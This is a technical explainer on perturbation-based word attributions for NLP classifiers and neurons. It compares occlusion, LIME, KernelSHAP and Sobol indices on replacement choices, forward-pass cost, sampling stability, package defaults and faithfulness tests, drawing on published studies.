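*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) argues for replacing a removed word instead of deleting it, using an imaginary classifier that labels all ungrammatical texts negative. Deleting "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece." leaves "It's a .", which the classifier would label negative because it is ungrammatical. Many words in a positive review would then look important merely because removing them breaks the sentence. This would not happen in a negative review, because breaking a sentence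 would leave the label negative. Replacing "masterpiece" with "classic" or "failure" keeps the sentence grammatical.

They compared the resulting scores with those from deleting the token and from replacing it with the unknown token. They used RoBERTa classifiers on three tasks, and BERT proposed the replacement words. The table gives the average correlation within a text.

| Task | Correlation with deletion | Correlation with the unknown token |
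|---|---|---|
| Logical relations (MNLI) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The choice of replacement for a removed token clearly matters, most of all when the task is to judge grammar. The correlations don't show which scores are better, and Harbecke and Alt note that no general test for this exists.

A sampled word can add information of its own. In one example, the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", the word "forced" gets a high importance score only when a language model samples its replacements. Of 100 samples, the most frequent was "familiar" (nine times), which left the prediction negative. "Warm" came up four times and made the prediction almost certainly positive. Deleting "forced" barely changes the prediction, so the high score reflects the effect of the replacements.

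Harbecke and Alt also propose measuring how sensitive the target is to a position by the standard deviation of the predictions over the words sampled there. This measure does not depend on the original word.

Kim and colleagues developed nearly the same method, which they call input marginalization. In "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with padding lowers the probability of the positive class from 0.979 to 0.890, although a comma should hardly matter. Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977. "Not" gives 0.457, but BERT assigns it a low probability there, so it has little weight in the average. To save computation, they used only words with a probability above 10⁻⁵. This left an average of 791 candidates per position out of 30,522, and the scores still had a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full vocabulary.

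On SST-2, words that human annotators had marked as neutral scored 0.053 on average when a language model's predictions replaced them, and 0.175 when padding did. The scores also depend on the language model. Fine-tuning BERT to predict words in film reviews lowered the score of "film" in one review from 0.256 to 0.007. The scores may have become more accurate, or "film" may only have become easier to guess.

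### When the replacement restores the word

A good language model may put back the very word that the software removed. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, make this their main objection to input marginalization. If the model gives the original word the probability p, the score of an activation is

φ = (1 − p) · (g(x) − average of g over the other candidates).

In one review, BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.98 before "stone". The score of "stepping" is therefore at most 2% of the average change that the other candidates would cause, however strongly the unit responds to the word. Across three datasets, BERT's top prediction was the missing word in 49%, 60% and 65% of cases.

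The effect can reverse the importance ranking of two words. Suppose the invented unit responds to "very" as it does to "terribly" and to "bad" as it does to "boring", and a language model proposes the candidate replacements below.

| Removed word | Candidates, with probability and activation | Average | Score, sampled words | Score, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terribly | "a" (0.6, gives 1), "very" (0.4, gives 3) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2 |
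| boring | "bad" (0.5, gives 3), "boring" (0.4, gives 3), "good" (0.1, gives 1) | 2.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| film | "book" (0.4, gives 2), "day" (0.4, gives 2), "film" (0.2, gives 3) | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

"Boring" scores twice as much as "film" with deletion but only a quarter as much with sampled words, because "terribly" already suggests that something bad will follow. Excluding "boring" from the candidates raises its score only to 0.33, since "bad" has the same effect on the unit. Pham and colleagues also consider this exclusion, but object that it leaves only implausible candidates for highly predictable words.

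Replacing removed words with samples from a language model can also give credit to a word that has no effect on the unit. Suppose a unit is 1 if the text contains "boring" and 0 otherwise, and the text is "terribly boring". Suppose also that the language model fills in "boring" 40% of the time when only "terribly" remains, and never when neither word remains. The average activation is then 0.4 in the first case and 0 in the second, which gives Shapley values of 0.2 for "terribly" and 0.8 for "boring". "Terribly" gets 0.2 only because the language model is more likely to fill in "boring" when "terribly" is present.

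The dispute is partly about what a score should mean. Deleting a word shows how the unit behaves without it, while sampling replacements from a language model shows what the word adds beyond what that particular model predicts from the context. Someone who wants to know which words drive a unit usually wants to know how it behaves without them.

The evidence that seemed to favour sampled words also depended on how the words were replaced. Kim and colleagues tested their scores by replacing the highest-scoring words one by one, up to 20% of the text, and recording how fast the predicted probability fell. BERT supplied the new words in both this test and the method being tested. Pham and colleagues repeated the test on SST-2 and added a version that deletes the words. A lower number means a faster fall, which is a better result.

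| How the test removes words | Scores from deletion | Scores from padding | Scores from the unknown token | Scores from sampled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.424 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.473 |
| BERT's first guess | 0.507 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.492 |

In each row, the scores that use the same kind of replacement as the test do best. On four other measures that avoid this bias, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that replacing tokens with sampled words was better than deleting them.

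There is more reason to use natural replacements when many words are missing. On film reviews, deleting one token lowered the classifier's accuracy by 3.5 points, while removing about half the words, as LIME does, lowered it by 16.4. Some of the larger drop is expected because half the evidence is gone. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill LIME's gaps, the word scores did slightly but consistently better in tests that remove the top-scoring words and retrain the classifier. However, they agreed slightly less with the words people highlighted, with F1 falling from 0.568 to 0.557.

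Filling many gaps at once is also harder for the language model, because each new word has to fit the others. Harbecke and Alt warn that combining their method with SHAP could increase the language model's errors. Explanations that rewrite a text to change its class involve a related trade-off. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) found that large language models write natural alternatives, but that these often fail to change the classifier's output.

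The mask token does not fully avoid the problem either. BERT learns to predict masked words during pre-training, and a fine-tuned classifier may keep some of this ability. In "terribly [gap] film", the hidden vector at the mask could therefore encode something like "bad" after a few layers. Blocking attention to the position keeps this information from reaching other tokens.

Deletion or blocked attention is a reasonable first choice for explaining a single activation, since neither inserts a new token. Repeating the explanation with the mask token then shows which scores depend on the replacement. Replacing removed words with sampled ones is more useful as an additional check when a method removes many words at once.

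### The size of the removed piece

Pieces of one word should be removed together. Suppose the tokenizer splits "terribly" into "terri" and "bly", and the invented unit detects the word from either piece alone. Removing just one piece changes nothing, so both score zero, and no combination of the two scores recovers the word's true effect of 2. If the unit detects the word only when both pieces are present, each piece scores 2 and their sum is 4. Removing the whole word gives 2 in both cases.

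Removing only some pieces of a word also creates odd inputs. BERT's vocabulary has separate entries for "able" as a whole word and as a word ending. Its tokenizer splits "unaffable" into "un", "aff" and "able", so deleting the first two pieces leaves the ending without the rest of its word. Tokenizing the shortened text again would replace the ending with the entry for the whole word "able".

Interpreto's *Occlusion* reference page lists several ways to combine token scores into word or sentence scores, including the mean, the sum and the maximum. The default is the mean, which differs from the sum whenever a word has several tokens with non-zero scores.

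The best way to represent a removed piece of text depends on its size. Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves natural text, so a language model has little to repair, whereas replacing it with a dozen mask tokens in a row produces text unlike any real review. Deleting a clause is less reliable. Removing "although the acting is good" leaves a complete sentence, but removing the main clause does not.

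Scores for larger pieces may also depend less on a classifier's random initialization. Zafar and colleagues compared two BERT classifiers of film reviews that differed only in their initialization, and the top quarter of the ranking overlapped more for sentences than for tokens. They also compared a trained classifier with one whose upper weights were random, where low overlap is better. The top quarters shared no sentences in almost half the cases. This second result is partly due to chance, because reviews contain few sentences. If a review has ten sentences, two random selections of two sentences have none in common 62% of the time.

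Special tokens normally stay in place. The software often reads the activation at the CLS token, so removing that token would remove the activation being explained. The CLS token can also be essential to the rest of the computation. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) leaves it and similar global tokens unmasked in its tests of image classifiers, because masking them causes a large drop in performance. *Tracing the Evidence* likewise does not remove the chat template's tokens.

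Sometimes ordinary words should stay too. Four of Hase and colleagues' six datasets pair a document with a query, such as a question about it. They never removed the query, because it specifies what to look for in the document. Without the question, a unit that detects its answer might not activate at all, and every word of the document would then score zero.

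## Number of forward passes, cost and stability

Occlusion takes 21 forward passes to explain a 20-word text, while exact Shapley values take more than a million. LIME, KernelSHAP and Sobol indices usually sample the possible removals, so the user decides how many passes to run. Smaller samples give less stable scores, and units that rarely activate need the largest samples.

### Passes for a 20-word text

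| Method | Passes for d words | Passes for 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | d + 1 | 21 |
| Occlusion of single words and pairs | 1 + d + d(d − 1)/2 | 211 |
| Shapley values from 25 random orders | 25d + 1 | 501 |
| Sobol indices with N = 32 | N(d + 2) | 704 |
| LIME | n | the user's choice |
| KernelSHAP | n | the user's choice |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^d | 1,048,576 |

Running time is roughly proportional to these counts. On an image classifier, Fel and colleagues measured 6.4 seconds for Sobol indices with 3,936 passes and 13.2 seconds for RISE with 8,000. RISE averages random masks, weighting each by the class score it produces. Both methods ran at about 600 passes per second. At that speed, the 20-word text would take 0.03 seconds with occlusion, 1.2 seconds with Sobol indices and 29 minutes with exact Shapley values. A text classifier on a newer graphics card would run at a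 different speed, but the ratios between the methods' times would be similar.

Batch size also affects running time. Captum's *KernelShap* reference page gives a default of one altered text per call to the model, and Interpreto's *KernelSHAP* page gives a default of four. Processing 1,000 altered texts takes 250 calls in batches of four but only 32 calls in batches of 32, and the scores are the same apart from rounding.

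Short texts don't need sampling. A text of 12 words has 4,096 presence vectors, fewer than the 5,000 altered texts that the LIME package runs by default. Running the classifier once on each presence vector removes the sampling error from LIME, KernelSHAP and Sobol indices. This also works for a longer review if the units are sentences, since ten sentences have only 1,024 presence vectors.

Sampling replacement words multiplies the number of forward passes. If occlusion averages over ten sampled replacements for each word, a 20-word text takes 201 passes instead of 21. With the 791 candidates per position that Kim and colleagues used on average, it takes about 15,800, not counting the language model's own passes.

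### Package defaults

The default sample sizes differ by a factor of 200 for LIME and more than 80 for KernelSHAP. The table gives the number of altered versions of a 20-word text, with each word treated as one feature.

| Package | LIME | KernelSHAP | Sobol indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5,000 | | |
| SHAP | | 2,088 | |
| Captum | 25 | 25 | |
| Xplique | 150 | 800 | 704 (N = 32) |
| Interpreto | 100 | 1,000 | 704 (N = 32) |

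The SHAP package, the best-known implementation of KernelSHAP, uses 2d + 2,048 altered inputs. DIANNA, a library that wraps the LIME package's text explainer, also uses 5,000. On Captum's pages for LIME and KernelSHAP, the code sets 25 samples, but the description below it gives the default as 50. The Xplique figures come from its pages for LIME, *Kernel Shap* and Sobol indices. Xplique's Sobol routine accepts only images, and its default grid of 8 × 8 regions takes 2,112 passes. The 704 in the table is the number of passes for 20 words with the same N.

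Poché and colleagues write that attributions typically take 10 to 100 forward passes, which fits Interpreto's default for LIME but is far below its default for KernelSHAP. An example in Jourdan and Poché's *Interpreto attribution tutorial* runs LIME with 20 altered texts on a seven-word question. Running all 128 combinations of the question's words would take only about a hundred more passes. For a 20-word text, 20 altered texts would be too few to determine the regression's 21 coefficients.

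Other defaults can matter more than the sample size. Since version 0.47.0, SHAP has limited the explanation to ten features by default. In a 20-word text, at least ten words therefore get a score of zero, and the others share the whole change in activation. Setting `l1_reg="num_features(20)"` lets every word get a nonzero score. The earlier default used a statistical criterion to choose the number of features whenever the sample covered less than 20% of the combinations. Upgrading the package can therefore change an explanation even if the model, text and random seed stay the same.

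Captum's default lasso penalty has also changed, from 1.0 in an older version of the documentation to 0.01 in the current source. For the invented unit, with equal weights and each feature removed independently half the time, the old penalty sets all three slopes to zero, while the new one barely changes them. An explanation should therefore name the package version as well as the method.

### The cost of explaining 100 units

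Explaining many units takes little more computation than explaining one, because a single pass computes every unit's activation. For 100 neurons in layer 6 of a twelve-layer BERT, using the same altered texts for all of them requires 100 times fewer passes than explaining each separately. Stopping each pass after layer 6 saves about half of the remaining computation. The last column counts two half-length passes as one full pass.

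| Method | Units explained separately | Shared altered texts | Shared, stopping at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2,100 | 21 | 10.5 |
| Sobol indices, N = 32 | 70,400 | 704 | 352 |
| KernelSHAP, n = 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| LIME, n = 5,000 | 500,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |

The combined saving in compute is a factor of 200 for every method. Each pass must run as far as the deepest unit in the set, so adding one neuron from layer 9 raises the compute from one half to three quarters of a full pass. If the other units need far more altered texts than that neuron, running it separately may take less compute.

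With so few passes, memory can become the bottleneck. Storing all 6,144 latents of the news classifier's autoencoder at every position in 5,000 altered texts of 22 tokens each takes 2.7 gigabytes at four bytes per number. If the target is the maximum over positions, the software can compute it after each batch and discard the other values, which reduces storage to about 120 megabytes.

Caching identical texts also saves some passes. For a 20-word text, about 250 of the LIME package's 5,000 altered texts are empty, because it removes every word in one sample out of 20. Many of the texts missing only one or two words are also duplicates. Only about 4,000 of the 5,000 texts are distinct, so a cache would avoid about a fifth of the passes.

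### Four sources of instability

Two explanations of the same unit can differ because the software drew different random removals, or because someone changed the kernel width, the replacement or the text. Increasing n reduces only the differences caused by the random draw.

| What changes | Methods affected | Does a larger n help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random removals | LIME, KernelSHAP, Sobol indices | yes |
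| Kernel width or keep rate | LIME, Sobol indices | no |
| Replacement for removed words | all four | no |
| Wording of the text | all four | no |

Occlusion has no sampling noise, but its scores depend on the replacement and the wording. KernelSHAP's weights follow from the Shapley formula, so it has no kernel width to choose.

The kernel width can affect LIME's slopes more than the random sampling does. With LIME's own sampling of removals, the slope of "boring" for the invented unit is 0.83 without a kernel and 1.57 with the default kernel. A larger sample makes each estimate more precise but doesn't bring the two closer together.

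A small change of wording can alter the scores without changing the activation. For example, the unit that fires on "dull" or "boring" has the value 1 for both "a boring film" and "a dull and boring film". Adding "dull" nevertheless lowers the score for "boring" from 1 to 0 with occlusion, to 0.5 with KernelSHAP or an equally weighted LIME, and to 0.67 with the total Sobol index at a keep rate of one half. The unit really does depend less on "boring" when "dull" is present, so these changes are not estimation errors. An explanation of one sentence may therefore not hold for a close paraphrase.

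Testing paraphrases with occlusion takes few forward passes. Ten versions of a 20-word text take 210 passes, less than a third of the number needed for one set of Sobol indices with N = 32. If a word's score varies widely between versions, reporting the range is more informative than computing one version's score to three decimal places.

### Sampling error on the invented unit

For LIME with equal weights, independent half-removal and no penalty, the standard error of a slope is approximately

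SE ≈ 2 √(V(1 − R²)/n),

where V is the variance of the activation over the altered texts and R² measures the fit of the linear surrogate. The standard error is the typical distance between the slope from one random sample and the slope from all presence vectors. For "terribly boring film", V is 1.109 and R² is 0.83, so V(1 − R²) is 0.1875. With 100 samples,

SE ≈ 2 √(0.1875/100) ≈ 0.087.

Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

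| Samples | Standard error of each slope |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.173 |
| 100 | 0.087 |
| 400 | 0.043 |
| 5,000 | 0.012 |

The true slopes are 1.25 for "terribly" and "boring" and 0.75 for "film". With 100 samples, the difference between the estimates for "boring" and "film" has a standard error of about 0.087. The true gap of 0.5 is almost six times that, so the two words are very unlikely to swap order. "Terribly" and "boring" have the same true slope, so their order in any one run is random. More samples shrink the difference between their estimates but don't make the order more stable.

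Only the part of the activation that a linear model can't reproduce causes sampling error, because of the factor 1 − R². The invented unit's pre-activation has an R² of 1, so a sample of only four texts can give the exact slopes. If several runs on a real unit disagree, explaining the pre-activation may stabilise the scores with fewer forward passes than a larger sample would need, provided that the question can be answered using the pre-activation.

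The formula underestimates the error when n is close to the number of words. A regression on a 20-word text has to fit 21 coefficients, so 25 samples leave only four extra to average out the error. Captum's lasso still returns an answer because its penalty pulls uncertain slopes towards zero, but a slope that stays at zero across runs may only reflect the penalty.

Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable without making it more accurate. The LIME package's `random_state` setting does this, which helps reproduce a published explanation but hides the sampling error from anyone who runs the code twice to check. Sobol sequences have the same problem because they are deterministic unless scrambled, so two runs can give identical results even if N is far too small.

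### Sparse units need more samples

Most altered texts leave a sparse unit inactive and so reveal little about the words it needs. Suppose a unit is 1 when p particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. With independent half-removal, it is active in a share 2⁻ᵖ of the samples, and the slope of each needed word is 2¹⁻ᵖ. Putting these into the formula for the standard error and solving for n gives

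n ≈ (2ᵖ − 1 − p)/r²,

where r is the standard error as a fraction of the slope. The table uses r = 0.1, an error of 10%.

| Words needed | Samples for a 10% error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 400 |
| 4 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 2,600 |
| 8 | 24,700 |

For larger p, each additional word roughly doubles the number of samples needed. The slopes shrink faster than the noise, so an error that is small in absolute terms can be as large as the score itself. For the unit that needs five words, the error is about 7% of the slope with 5,000 samples, 51% with 100 and more than 100% with 25. A default of 25 or 100 samples could easily seem adequate when tested on class logits but give mostly noise for an SAE latent.

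Keeping each word with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5 makes the unit that needs five words active in 59% of the samples and reduces the number of samples needed for a 10% error from 2,600 to about 370. However, it also changes what the slopes measure.

KernelSHAP's sampling also produces more active texts than half-removal. Captum draws the number k of words to keep, with probability proportional to 1/(k(d − k)), and then picks k words at random. This makes very short and nearly complete texts common. In a 20-word text, the unit that needs five words is active in 21% of KernelSHAP's samples, compared with 3% under half-removal.

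Random orders scale better still for very sparse units. Every order ends with the full text, so the unit turns on at some point, and the word added at that point gets all the credit. For a unit that needs p words, a relative error of r takes about (p − 1)/r² orders. Captum's default of 25 orders gives an error of 40% for a unit that needs five words. Reducing that to 10% takes 400 orders, or 8,001 passes on a 20-word text, about three times as many as LIME. The two methods take about the same number of passes at seven words. At eight, random orders take 14,001 passes and LIME takes 24,700.

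### More accurate Shapley estimates from the same passes

Covert and Lee propose paired sampling for KernelSHAP. Whenever the software draws a set of words to keep, it also runs the classifier on a text containing only the other words. For example, it pairs "terribly film" with "boring". Each pair therefore tests every word once present and once absent.

Pairing works so well because interactions between two words no longer cause sampling error. Suppose a unit needs both "dull" and "boring". It adds z₁z₂ for one text of the pair and (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) for the other. The difference is

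z₁z₂ − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) = z₁ + z₂ − 1,

which is linear in the two words. A linear surrogate can fit it exactly, so the regression returns one half for each word as soon as the pairs determine all the scores. For a 20-word text this takes at least 19 pairs, or 40 passes with the empty and full texts. By comparison, 25 random orders take 501 passes and still leave a standard error of 0.1 on a score of 0.5. Interactions among three or more words continue to cause errors, so very sparse units benefit less.

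The same idea makes estimates from random orders more stable. In the invented unit, adding "boring" raises the activation by between 0 and 2, depending on the word's place in the order. The average of two independent orders has a standard deviation of 0.63. If the second order is the reverse of the first, this falls to 0.24, because a word added early in one order is added late in the other.

Another improvement is to run the most heavily weighted texts once each instead of sampling them. In a 20-word text, running all 40 versions with only one word kept or only one removed eliminates the sampling error from 30% of the total weight. Adding the 380 versions with two words kept or two removed raises the share to 45%. In its release notes, ModelOriented, the group behind the R package kernelshap, describes a hybrid of this approach and sampling. It also reports that the package has dropped unpaired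 sampling.

Leverage-score sampling, which Musco and Witter proposed for Shapley values, changes how often each text size comes up. A leverage score measures how strongly one data point can pull a regression towards itself. In KernelSHAP's regression, a text with s of d words kept has the leverage

1/C(d, s).

There are C(d, s) such texts, so their leverage scores add up to 1 for every s. Sampling in proportion to leverage therefore makes all sizes from 1 to d − 1 equally likely. The regression then adjusts the weights to compensate for this sampling.

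The usual kernel favors texts with only one word kept or removed. According to the documentation of Alibi, another explanation library, most of the information about a feature comes from removing it alone or removing everything else. In a 20-word text, these cases make up 30% of the draws with the kernel and 11% with leverage sampling. Leverage sampling draws more middle-sized texts instead, which helps when the unit's activation varies among them. For the unit that needs five words, however, it lowers the share of active texts from 21% to 13%, so it is worth comparing both methods on the unit being explained.

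Covert and Lee also give a stopping rule. The software estimates the standard error of every score during the run and stops when the largest error is a small fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest scores, for example 1%. Dividing by the gap makes the rule independent of a neuron's arbitrary scale. But if all the words matter about equally, the gap is close to zero and the run continues for a long time to separate scores that hardly differ. ModelOriented found the convergence rule slightly too strict and relaxed it in kernelshap.

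### How quickly Sobol indices converge

Fel and colleagues measured convergence on 500 ImageNet images with an EfficientNet classifier. They divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid and computed a reference explanation for each method with 10,000 forward passes. They then compared each method's shorter runs with its reference using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

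| Passes | Sobol indices | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 7,000 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

Sobol indices also varied less between images, and Fel and colleagues report similar results for three other image classifiers.

The comparison probably favours Sobol indices somewhat. RISE reaches only 0.73 with 7,000 passes, which suggests that its 10,000-pass reference was noisy. For Sobol indices, a short run and the reference may use many of the same masks, since an unscrambled Sobol sequence always starts with the same points. Part of the agreement would then come from shared samples instead of convergence.

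In a second experiment, which doesn't use the reference, Fel and colleagues divided 2,000 images into 11 × 11 regions, deleted the highest-scoring regions first and recorded the class score. Lower results are better, and deleting regions at random gives 0.235.

| N | Passes | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 492 | 0.151 |
| 8 | 984 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 1,968 | 0.123 |
| 20 | 2,460 | 0.121 |
| 32 | 3,936 | 0.121 |

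The improvement stops at about N = 20. Xplique's documentation similarly recommends 16, 32 or 64 and calls larger values useless. But these results are averages over many images, and the scores for a single image can still change from run to run after the average levels off.

For text, N is a better guide than the number of passes, which also depends on the number of regions or words. In the first experiment, 1,000 passes correspond to N ≈ 20, which would take 440 passes on a 20-word text. The correlation of 0.8 does not carry over to text, because the image masks were not limited to zeros and ones and image class scores are rarely zero over most of the sample.

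The invented unit illustrates the error on text. With N = 32 independently drawn rows, and treating the variance V as known, the total index of "boring" is 0.51 with a standard error of about 0.13, and that of "film" is 0.17 with a standard error of about 0.04. Flipping the word in every row instead of swapping columns lowers the error for "boring" to 0.07 without increasing N. With N = 32, a sparse unit can easily be inactive on every text, so a recommendation to stop at 64 shouldn't be applied to such a unit without checking.

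### Choosing n

No single n suits every unit, but a short trial can find one. The thresholds below are rules of thumb.

1. If the budget allows all 2^d presence vectors, run them and skip the remaining steps.
2. Choose the replacement, the kernel width and the keep rate, and leave them fixed. Otherwise a change in the scores could come from the settings instead of the sample.
3. Draw five samples with different seeds. For LIME and KernelSHAP, start with n = 10(d + 1) altered texts in each, which is 210 for 20 words. For Sobol indices, start with N = 16 and scramble the sequence differently each time.
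4. Count the altered texts on which the unit is active. If a sample has fewer than about 20, raise the keep rate or explain the pre-activation, where that still answers the question. Otherwise, go directly to a larger n.
5. Compute the scores separately for each sample and compare the rankings.
6. If the rankings disagree on words whose order matters, double each sample and compare again. For LIME and KernelSHAP, keep the texts already run and add new ones.
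7. Once they agree, report the average of the five scores for each word, together with its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the five divided by √5.

The average of the five runs is more accurate than any one of them. For the unit that needs five words, with half-removal and equal weights, LIME's relative error per sample is about 35% at n = 210, 25% at 420 and 18% at 840. Averaging five samples of 840 reduces it to 8% and takes 4,200 passes, which is still fewer than the LIME package's default.

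In step 5, rankings can keep disagreeing however large n becomes. If only five of 20 words affect a unit, the other 15 have a true score of zero and their order is random in every run. Even if every run ranks those five words first, the average rank correlation between runs levels off at about 0.56, so a fixed target such as 0.9 would never be reached. It is better to check whether the same words rank highest, and to treat two words as tied when their scores differ by less than twice the standard error of the difference.

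When many units share the same altered texts, the unit with the least stable scores determines n. The additional passes also make the other units' scores more precise, with almost no extra compute. If a few very sparse units would require many more doublings, it takes less compute to give them a separate sample with a higher keep rate and report that rate alongside their scores.

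## Which attributions are faithful to the activation

An attribution is faithful to a unit if removing the words it scores highest changes the unit's activation more than removing other words does. A faithful attribution may not look sensible: if a detector of negative reviews responds to commas, it highlights the commas. Testing faithfulness therefore requires running the network again with words removed, rather than relying on a reader's judgement.

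### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve records the activation as the software removes words one by one, from highest score to lowest, without restoring any. The faster the activation falls, the better the ranking. For "terribly boring film", all four methods tie "terribly" and "boring" for first and put "film" last. The table compares an order that fits this ranking with its reverse.

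| Words removed | Order: boring, terribly, film | Order: film, terribly, boring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The area under the first curve, with straight lines between the points, is 2 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.5. Dividing by the three steps and the starting activation of 3 gives 0.28. The reverse order gives 0.39, and the average over all six possible orders is 0.31. The four methods therefore do better than chance, but they all get the same result because the curve depends only on the order of the words. For the same reason, it can't show whether scores of 2, 2 and 1 are better than 7/6, 7/6 and 2/3.

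It doesn't test the whole order. Removing "boring", then "film", then "terribly" also gives 0.28. No single word activates the unit, so the order doesn't matter after the first removal.

An insertion curve starts from the empty text and adds the highest-scoring words first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Adding "boring", "terribly" and "film" in that order gives activations of 0, 0, 2 and 3, an area of 0.39. Putting "film" second lowers the area to 0.28, so the insertion area reflects this mistake, while the deletion area does not. If both curves replace missing words in the same way, the insertion curve for a ranking is the deletion curve for the reversed ranking, read backwards.

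Both curves should track the unit's activation, not the class score. Suppose a unit detects the topic of cinema and responds only to "film". A correct attribution gives "film" all the credit, but deleting "film" may leave the score for "negative review" unchanged. A test based on the class score would then reject a correct explanation of the unit.

### Random orders as a control

A sparse unit often turns off after a few words are removed in any order, so a steep curve is weak evidence of faithfulness without a random control. The table shows how many words in a 20-word text are removed before a unit turns off, or added before it turns on.

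| Unit | Deletion, best order | Deletion, random order | Insertion, best order | Insertion, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of five words required | 1 | 3.5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| Either of two words enough | 2 | 14 | 1 | 7 |

If a unit requires five words, a ranking with one of them at the top and the other four at the bottom gets a perfect deletion curve. Its insertion curve is poor, because the unit stays off until the last of the five returns. If either of two words is enough, a ranking needs only one of them near the top for a good insertion curve, but both for a good deletion curve. Occlusion gives every word a score of zero in this second case, so its ranking is arbitrary and does no better on average than a random one.

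The random-order control takes little extra computation when there are many units. Twenty random orders of a 20-word text require at most 380 partial texts, and the same forward passes can be used for every unit. Each unit's own ranking adds at most 19 more. The average should cover only texts on which the unit is active, and each curve should be divided by its starting activation so that the texts with the largest activations don't dominate the average.

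A deletion test favours attributions that use the same replacement as the test, as Pham and colleagues found for class scores. Running the test once with deletion and once with the mask token shows whether a method's lead depends on this match.

### Units whose rule is known in advance

Deletion curves compare rankings with one another, but if a unit follows a known rule, we can check its attributions against a correct answer. The simplest way to get such a unit is to write the rule as a program, as Mardaoui and Garreau did when they tested LIME on a model that detects the word "food", or the words "about" and "everything" together. A faithful method should score the words in the rule higher than the others.

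The rules should cover each method's known weak points, such as interchangeable words for occlusion, the detector of "not" and "bad" for KernelSHAP, and a word that lowers the activation for Sobol indices.

The correct attribution is also known for some units in a real network. In BERT's embedding layer, before any self-attention, the vector at each position depends only on the token there, its position and its segment. If the target is one coordinate of the vector for "boring", then "boring" should get all the credit and every other word none, provided that the replacement keeps the positions fixed. If another word gets credit, the code has an error, such as reading the wrong position after a deletion.

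The same layer can supply a unit that responds to interchangeable words, such as "dull" and "boring". Its activation is the maximum projection, over all positions, onto a direction on which the embeddings of both words have large projections. These checks are necessary but not sufficient, since a method that passes them may still fail on a unit in layer 9 that combines dozens of words.

### Word deletion on IMDB

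The published comparisons on text classifiers are mostly about class scores. In 2021, Fel and colleagues tested occlusion and Sobol indices on 1,000 IMDB film reviews, using a fine-tuned BERT and a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network that reads the text word by word in both directions. They deleted up to 20 words per review, starting with the words that the attribution method scored highest, and tracked the classifier's prediction score. A lower prediction score after deletion indicates a more faithful attribution.

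| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.531 | 0.440 |
| Signed Sobol indices | 0.598 | 0.461 |
| Sobol indices | 0.662 | 0.523 |
| Four gradient methods | 0.682–0.689 | 0.529–0.541 |

Part of the gap between occlusion and Sobol indices arises because Sobol indices have no sign. They can rank a word that opposes the class first, and deleting that word raises the class score. Giving the Sobol indices the signs of the occlusion scores improves the BERT result by 0.064.

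Fel and colleagues attribute the rest to the removal rate. Their masks removed half the words on average, often including words critical to the decision. When they removed only about 5%, Sobol indices reached 0.527 on BERT, practically the same as occlusion. Because the two methods score nearly the same at that rate, this result is stronger evidence for removing few words than for using either method.

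The text experiment has no random control, so it doesn't show whether the gradient methods, at about 0.68, do better than chance. It also doesn't include LIME or KernelSHAP.

The image experiments in the same paper do have a random control, and occlusion did worse than random on all four classifiers. On ResNet50V2, it scored 0.350, against 0.235 for random deletion (lower is better). Redundant regions could bring occlusion's score close to random, but would not make it this much worse. The cause may be a reversed sign. The paper describes occlusion as giving each region the prediction that remains after that region is covered. Sorting by that number, instead of by the fall in the prediction, would delete the least important regions first.

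### The opposite ranking a year earlier

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) found gradient methods best and occlusion among the worst. It compared them with LIME and Shapley values from random orders on three tasks: logical relations between sentences (e-SNLI), film reviews and the sentiment of tweets. For each task, the team trained five copies each of BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network.

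To measure faithfulness, they masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, highest score first, and calculated the area under the curve of the classifier's F1 score. A lower area means more faithful attributions. The table gives some of the results for BERT.

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
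| Shapley values, sampled | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Gradient × input, length | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient alone, length | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |

The formula printed in the paper uses the fall in F1, so higher scores would be better, but according to the caption, lower scores are better. The caption must be right, because random masking scores 56.5 on tweets. If that were the average fall from a starting F1 of 78, masking the first tenth of the tokens would already have reduced BERT to roughly the level of an untrained network.

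The gradient methods clearly do best on e-SNLI and tweets. On film reviews, the best of them only match random scores, and occlusion is 20 points worse than random. That test set has only 199 reviews, which average 835 tokens, more than the 512 that this BERT model accepts.

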